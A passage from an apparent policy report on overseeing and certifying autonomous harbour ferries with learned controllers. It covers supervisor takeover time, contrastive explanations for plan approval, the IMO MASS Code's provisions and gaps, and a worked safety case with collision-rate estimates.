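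Interviews on working ships suggest that the change in attitude starts early. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that navigators on two highly automated vessels described moving from hands-on steering to a "backup" role. Some called the automation Betty and said that she was taking care of the docking. They praised its ability to dock in fog with no visibility, but one complained that it could "do weird things". These navigators were on board, where they could look out of the window and feel the ship move. Someone ashore would have fewer clues that the automation was behaving strangely.

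The employer's rules can also affect the decision to take over. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations* (Aarset, 2026) reports a concern raised by two NTNU researchers, Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Ole Andreas Alsos, about the automated ferries planned for Norway's Lavik–Oppedal route. If operators incur penalties for taking control, they may hesitate when they should intervene. Nobody has measured this effect on the route, but the worry is reasonable. With 11.8 seconds available, a supervisor who spends five of them wondering whether an intervention will count against the company loses more time than a clearer display is likely to save. An operator should be able to stop the ferry without having to justify a false alarm, whatever the legal duties of the master (the person responsible for the ship).

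The command then has to reach the ferry. *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, a concept paper from NTNU, proposes running a copy of the ship's control system ashore so that the operator can still follow events during a short break in communication. It also proposes a simple display that appears during an alarm and helps the operator catch up quickly. The copy would be useful for a ship on a steady course, but it couldn't show a kayak that appeared after the link failed. The operator also couldn't use the copy to stop the ferry, so the ferry needs its own response to a lost link.

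### Intervention, approval and review

There is little evidence that detailed explanations help a supervisor who has to intervene within seconds. The decision support system in Veitch's experiment improved performance, so information on the screen can help under time pressure. But showing the system's reasoning slowed van de Merwe's navigators, and the kayak encounter leaves no time for that delay. The most useful emergency display would probably show only the ferry's and kayak's tracks, the point where they meet and the seconds left to start braking. Even with that display, the ferry shouldn't rely on a person to brake.

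A supervisor who approves a plan in advance has minutes to study it. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed several unmanned vehicles of different types. A program recommended a first and a second plan for each of 24 missions, and was sometimes wrong. Participants performed better when the program showed more of its reasoning, and they took no longer to respond. This is better evidence for oversight than a test of understanding because participants had to choose between plans, although the task did not involve steering a vessel through traffic.

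In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried plan approval with four experienced marine officers. Each officer saw four simulated encounters, two with a single vessel and two with several, and accepted or declined the manoeuvre that a collision-avoidance planner proposed. The screen compared the proposal with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as slowing down or turning to port. The program simulated the traffic in advance to predict when the planner would next leave its route, so the officers could decide before then.

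The explanations are contrastive, meaning they give the reason for choosing one manoeuvre over another. The planner scores every manoeuvre by adding up separate penalties for things like collision risk, breaking the collision rules and leaving the planned course. The program finds the penalty that is lower for the proposed manoeuvre than for the alternative by the largest margin, and turns it into a sentence about something a navigator knows, such as the closest distance to the other ship.

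For the ferry, the costs might be:

| | Turn and pass behind the kayak | Slow down and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 |
| Change of course | 3 | 0 |
| Change of speed | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 7 |

The turn's total score is better by 2 points, and its largest advantage is 4 points on collision risk. The screen would therefore display, as the reason for the turn, that it keeps the ferry further from the kayak.

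Feedback from the four officers suggested that such explanations helped them understand what the system was trying to achieve. They most valued the explanations, which could also add to their mental workload, in encounters with several vessels. The team suggests showing them on demand or only in some situations. The feedback shows what these officers found useful, but four people are too few to show whether explanations lead to better decisions.

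The method also has a bias that could matter for oversight, because it mentions only a cost on which the proposal is better. In the table, slowing down is better by 3 points on course, but the explanation would omit that. A supervisor who is supposed to reject bad plans should also see the strongest argument against each one. If the planner has the kayak in the wrong place, the collision-risk figures and the explanation will both be wrong. The study couldn't test how officers cope with such errors, because its planner always knew the exact positions of the other vessels.

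Even so, the experiments best support using readable predictions when the supervisor has minutes to approve a manoeuvre. The extra reading time is then a minor drawback, the supervisor can ask for another manoeuvre, and a delay of a few seconds in the link doesn't matter. This works for foreseeable decisions, such as which side of a moored ship to pass or whether to cross ahead of a convoy, but there is no time for approval when a kayak suddenly comes out from behind a pier.

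Investigators have days or weeks after an incident, so slow reading and a busy operator are not problems. If the ferry stored its forecasts every second, an investigator could check whether the kayak was missing from them, which would suggest a fault in perception. If the kayak was there but moving in the wrong direction, that would suggest a fault in the traffic forecast. If the controller predicted a close pass and went ahead, that would suggest a fault in the reward or policy. The recordings should include the video and the commands sent, because a stored forecast shows only what the controller predicted, which may differ from what happened.

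None of the experiments with navigators measured whether readable forecasts improve an investigator's review. Investigators could learn a system's weaknesses case by case, as Vasanthan and colleagues say testers do, but a readable forecast won't explain every accident. Vaaler's team used a readable safety filter and could explain only one of the three collisions it failed to prevent.

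## What maritime rules and safety cases require

Before the ferry can carry passengers, someone has to decide whether its tests, proofs, monitors and supervisors make it safe enough. For most ships, the government whose flag the ship flies makes this decision. Maritime law calls that government the Administration. Since July 2026, Administrations have had an international code to guide them on autonomous ships, but it doesn't cover the ferry.

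### A non-binding code for cargo ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July but is non-binding, so the full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), uses "should" in nearly all its provisions for ships and their operators. MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that IMO plans to draft a binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

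The Code supplements SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, which was written for ships with a crew on board. It covers individual functions as well as whole ships, so it can apply to a fully crewed cargo ship if software takes over the steering. Its general standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but it sets no numerical limit, such as a maximum collision rate.

The Code's provisions on specific functions start with a goal and then become more concrete. For navigation, the goal is safe navigation, and one requirement under it is that the ship has a means of avoiding collisions in accordance with the COLREGs. The "expected performance" for that requirement includes changing course or speed in a way that is "both timely and in accordance with safe operating limits". The Code doesn't define "timely", so a developer and an Administration have to agree on what it means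 for each ship.

### Why the ferry falls outside it

The Code applies to cargo ships covered by the first chapter of SOLAS, which mainly concerns international voyages. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships in non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The ferry carries passengers, is far below 500 gross tonnage and never leaves its harbour.

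Morgan (2026), in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*, reports that IMO will consider including passenger ships as it gains experience with the voluntary code. He calls the delay pragmatic because passengers make safety and liability much more complex. But the delay means the first international rules cover ore carriers in mid-ocean and not the boats that pass closest to swimmers. The rules also would not have covered the research craft in the Lake Erie collision, which was 16 feet long and belonged to a government agency.

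These vessels fall under national rules, so two neighbouring countries could require different evidence for the same ferry. Zeabuz carried 1,500 people in its 2022 passenger trial, before the Code was in place. National bodies can also develop their own assurance methods. The German maritime agency, for example, developed VerifAI, a procedure for auditing systems module by module.

An authority could also borrow from the Code, but one provision would be awkward for ferries. Under it, a ship's master may work ashore only while nobody is on board, so a ferry could not carry passengers with its master ashore, however good its controller was. Torghatten, which eventually aims to monitor Estelle from shore, would need to keep a master on the boat or persuade the Swedish authorities to apply a different rule.

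### Five steps to approval

Suppose the ferry's national authority decides to follow the Code's approval process anyway. The developer and the authority would work through five steps, some of which can overlap:

| Step | Main documents or activities | What this could mean for the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations, first risk assessment | Daylight crossings in wind up to 10 m/s and current up to 0.4 m/s, with a learned policy steering |
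| Preliminary approval | Full risk assessment, division of tasks between people and software, test plan | The filter brakes in an emergency, and the supervisor approves planned manoeuvres |
| Testing | Simulation, tests of each system, full-scale tests | Simulated encounters, then crossings without passengers |
| Final approval | Summary of why the vessel is as safe as a conventional one | The safety argument, with evidence for each part |
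| Operation | Surveys, and a new risk assessment of whatever changes | A review before one supervisor takes on a second ferry |

During testing, the authority can issue a provisional certificate for a stated period and area. The Code recommends extra protection at this stage, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For the ferry, this could be a helmsman on board who can take the controls.

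The test plan should include inputs that are incorrect, unexpected, out of order or mistimed. Such tests are useful for learned controllers, since late position data made one of the catamaran's policies fail more often. The Code recommends simulations or model tests before the full-scale tests but states that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". It sets no minimum number of tests of either kind, so the developer must propose the numbers and get the authority to accept them.

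The risk assessment has to consider three kinds of hazard. Random hazards include failures such as a thruster breaking. Systematic hazards come from poor working methods, such as engineers forgetting to include the thrusters' delay in the simulator. Systemic hazards come from interactions between parts, even if none of them has broken. Model exploitation is an example of a systemic hazard, because a planner can work as designed, with a world model that is accurate on average, and still choose a plan that fails.

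The assessment must also cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is higher. A policy and a safety filter that use the same camera are not independent, because neither can respond to a swimmer the camera misses. An authority that took this provision seriously would probably ask for a second type of sensor.

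### Software rules without machine learning

The Code never mentions machine learning, neural networks or artificial intelligence. It is meant to be "technology neutral", and it uses the word "agent" for either a human or a piece of software that controls something. The announcement on MarineLink, however, mentions "AI-enabled" ships. The Code's chapter on software covers explainability and unintended bias, which are common themes in AI guidelines.

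Some of the provisions are difficult to apply to a learned controller. Every autonomous system needs a stated set of conditions in which it can work, and should be able to detect whether it is still within them. Detection is easy for a wind speed limit, because a ferry can carry a wind gauge. But the network may encounter something missing from its training data, such as a hull fouled with weed, even when the wind is well within the limit. If nobody listed hull fouling as a condition, the ferry could formally comply while the network's predictions were wrong. An authority could address this by requiring a run-time monitor.

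Under the Code, software should also be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". On a strict reading, the developer must be able to explain every command, which is hard with a policy of 35,000 weights. However, the Code then describes the aim as giving staff an "appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed, with data sources and design procedures that others can audit. A developer could achieve this with good documentation. An authority that chose the strict reading should also test whether the explanations are faithful, since the Code has no such test and a display can show a convincing but false reason for a turn.

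The Code also leaves unclear whether retraining a controller calls for an additional survey. It calls for one after major modifications, which may include software updates that could affect "compatibility, security and stability". Retraining can make a vessel pass closer to kayaks without affecting any of the three. Other provisions call for reviewing the concept of operations whenever software changes and for testing software throughout its life. An authority therefore has good grounds to demand new tests after retraining, but the Code doesn't specify how many. The binding version could settle whether a survey is needed by listing retraining as a major modification.

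The record-keeping provisions are clearer. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including any automated decisions. For the ferry, the data should include the forecasts, commands and video that an investigator would need, and any changes the filter made.

### When the vessel leaves its operating envelope

The Code separates three levels of trouble. If one of the ferry's thrusters fails but the others still give enough thrust for a normal crossing, the ferry is in a degraded state and may continue. If a second thruster fails and the ferry can no longer operate within its envelope, it should enter a predefined fallback state, such as going slowly to the nearest berth. If it can't enter that state, the operator activates a contingency plan, perhaps by sending a tug.

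A fallback must avoid harm to people, other ships and infrastructure, and must not itself create an intolerable risk. Depending on the risk assessment, the vessel may need more than one independent fallback available at any time, which fits the evidence that stopping isn't always safe.

The form that accompanies the ship's certificate includes the order in which fallbacks apply, if there is one. If the order is fixed and "hold position" comes before "leave the channel", the ferry will first hold position when a large ship comes up the channel, even though it should leave. The developer would do better to tie each fallback to the conditions in which it is safe, and to test how the ferry chooses between them. The Code requires each fallback to be testable but gives no method for testing the choice.

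### The master and the remote operations centre

Every ship under the Code must have a human master, who remains responsible no matter how much the software does. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. When command passes to another master ashore, the new master needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators' qualifications should at least meet the international training standards for seafarers. Only one place may control the ship at a time, and a failure at the centre must not put the ship in an unsafe state. The controls for overriding the navigation system should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system. An override that ran on the same computer as the ferry's policy would therefore be unacceptable.

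The Code does not limit how many ships one operator may supervise, but it requires a staffing document for each ship and, when a centre operates several ships, an approved plan for sharing watches and other tasks. It also lists adding a second ship as an example of a change that may require a review.

Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to take control, and should always be prepared to do so. In the encounter with a kayak 120 m ahead, the ferry's supervisor has 11.8 seconds, but a takeover can last more than 20. The ferry can't meet this provision at 2.5 m/s if it relies on the supervisor to prevent such a collision. The developer could lower the speed to 1.5 m/s or use the filter for emergency braking. If the filter handles emergency braking, the supervisor would still have ample time for most decisions, but listing the supervisor as a safeguard against kayaks that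 appear suddenly would be misleading.

IMO has postponed some of the hardest questions about people. The main part of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, and that the Committee decided to consider it during the trial phase. One delegation argued that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as part of a ship's bridge, a question that affects the rules on keeping watch. The final text leaves that decision to each Administration.

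### Classification societies and European law

Many governments let classification societies inspect ships on their behalf, and the Code allows these societies to issue its certificates. For software quality, the Code refers to existing documents, including an International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) requirement for computer-based systems and IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. Neither is specific to neural networks, so a society that follows them still has to decide what evidence a learned policy needs.

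Riviera's *Autonomy must be fit for purpose as MASS Code is finalised*, published before the Code was adopted, reports that IACS wanted a stronger emphasis on safety assurance, inherently safer design and clearer expectations of how autonomy should fit into existing maritime frameworks. DNV, one of the classification societies, has published a recommended practice on the assurance of AI-enabled systems.

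The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 has little direct effect on ships. It lists marine equipment among products that already have their own safety laws, and most of its requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to these products. Instead, the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it sets technical specifications and testing standards under the Marine Equipment Directive. That directive concerns equipment that international treaties require ships to carry, which may not include a learned steering policy on a harbour ferry.

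### A short safety case for the ferry

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The Code doesn't use the term, but the summary that a developer submits for final approval serves much the same purpose. The main claim for the ferry might be that, on daylight crossings within its limits on wind and current, it is at least as safe as a conventional ferry with a crew. Four narrower claims could support it:

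| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The world model predicts the ferry's motion accurately enough | Brake tests, matched trials on the water, run-time monitoring | Currents that the ferry has not yet entered |
| The policy rarely gives a dangerous command, even with the filter off | Simulated encounters, including a search for failures, repeated after retraining | Kayakers who behave differently from the simulated ones |
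| The filter stops the ferry before any fixed obstacle it knows about | A proof that assumes braking of at least 0.06 m/s², supported by regular brake tests | Obstacles detected less than 52 m away, or not at all |
| The supervisor takes over in time when the software needs help | Timed takeovers in the remote operations centre, with unannounced events | Dangers that leave less than 20 seconds |

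An assessor should ask whether the ferry could still hit somebody if all four claims were true. It could if the camera missed a swimmer, because the first three claims don't cover detection and the supervisor might not see the swimmer on the video in time. The case therefore needs a fifth claim, that the sensors detect people and boats while the ferry still has room to stop.

Some invented numbers show how much this claim matters. Suppose the policy gives a dangerous command in 1 encounter in 1,000, the filter fails to correct 1 in 100 of these commands, and the supervisor prevents half of the remaining collisions. If the failures are independent, the collision rate is

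1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1 in 200,000 encounters

At 20 encounters a day, this is one collision in about 27 years. Now suppose the camera also misses a boat on a collision course in 1 encounter in 10,000. The policy and the filter then fail together, and only the supervisor is left:

1/10,000 × 1/2 = 1 in 20,000 encounters

Adding the two rates gives one collision in about 18,200 encounters, or one every two and a half years. The developer could try to reduce this rate in several ways:

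| Change | Average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 years |
| Filter fails ten times less often | 2.7 years |
| Policy gives ten times fewer dangerous commands | 2.7 years |
| Added radar detects nine in ten of the boats the camera misses | 14 years |

A tenfold improvement in the policy or the filter hardly changes the result, because most collisions are with boats that neither can detect. The radar helps far more, though its benefit might be smaller in practice because a small plastic kayak that is hard to see on camera may also reflect little radar signal.

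Detection is also the hardest of the five claims to support with evidence. If the developer tows a floating dummy past the ferry 300 times and the camera detects it every time, the trials show only that the miss rate for that dummy is probably below 1%. The example assumed a miss rate a hundred times lower. A safety case can't supply the missing evidence, but it lets the authority see what is missing before the ferry carries passengers. The authority could then require a lower speed, a second sensor or a lookout on board.

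A developer writes a safety case to win approval, and so may be tempted to include only favourable evidence. Someone outside the company should therefore look for ways the main claim could be false, with access to both the failed and the successful tests.

### Setting goals or prescribing tests

The MASS Code mostly sets goals and leaves the developer to propose the evidence. Morgan defends this approach, arguing that the technology changes faster than any normal cycle of regulation. A detailed rulebook written now could be out of date before it became binding. In the IMO debate, some delegations similarly warned against creating unintended barriers while the technology and experience with it were still developing. Goals also make sense because vessels as different as an ore carrier and a wind farm service boat could hardly share one set of tests.

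The developer knows far more about the controller than the authority does, which weakens the authority's review. The developer could propose 10,000 simulated encounters, most of them easy, and an authority without its own experts might accept them. The Committee heard that many developing countries lack the technical expertise, regulatory preparation and institutions to oversee autonomous ships effectively. Two Administrations could also approve controllers of very different quality against the same goal, and nobody could compare the results.

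Prescribed tests would solve some of these problems. An authority might require every ferry to stop for a dummy that appears 60 m ahead, in 50 out of 50 attempts. The result would be easy to check and compare between developers. But a perfect score would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. If the test were published in full, developers could also train their policies on it, perhaps without improving how the ferry responds to a swimmer at 55 m or one who approaches from the side.

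For learned controllers, it seems best for the authority to keep the general goals but prescribe a minimum amount of evidence: how many encounters the developer must simulate, how many full-scale trials must follow, and which sensor and thruster failures the tests must include. The authority could then draw the exact encounters at random after the developer has fixed the network's weights, and draw new ones after each retraining. The developer would know what kind of test to expect but couldn't train the network on the specific encounters. The authority would need its own simulator or one shared with other countries. Sharing one could also help governments with few experts.

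### The trial phase

IMO plans to use experience with the voluntary Code to improve the binding one. As of early October 2026, the Committee had not decided how this trial phase will work. Its next session is in December, when, according to MarineLink, it is due to re-establish the working group that will develop the framework. In *IMO's autonomous ship code*, Shipping Australia expects the session to discuss which data to collect and what types of evidence to use, and argues that the phase should stress-test the Code rather than be a passive reporting exercise.

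The road map attached to the Code includes data collection, data analysis and drafting the binding text. It provides for four summaries of the data and one comprehensive report. It also includes a check on whether the binding version is mature enough, which could change the date it enters into force.

The data that operators report will largely determine what IMO can learn. If they report only collisions, a few dozen ships could sail for years and produce almost nothing to analyse. Reports of how often a filter changed a command, a supervisor took over or a vessel entered a fallback state would provide information much sooner. To be useful for learned controllers, each report would also have to record whether a neural network was steering and which version of it. The Code's own record forms require a list and description of the key systems but not these details, so a developer could describe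 a learned policy simply as "autonomous navigation system".
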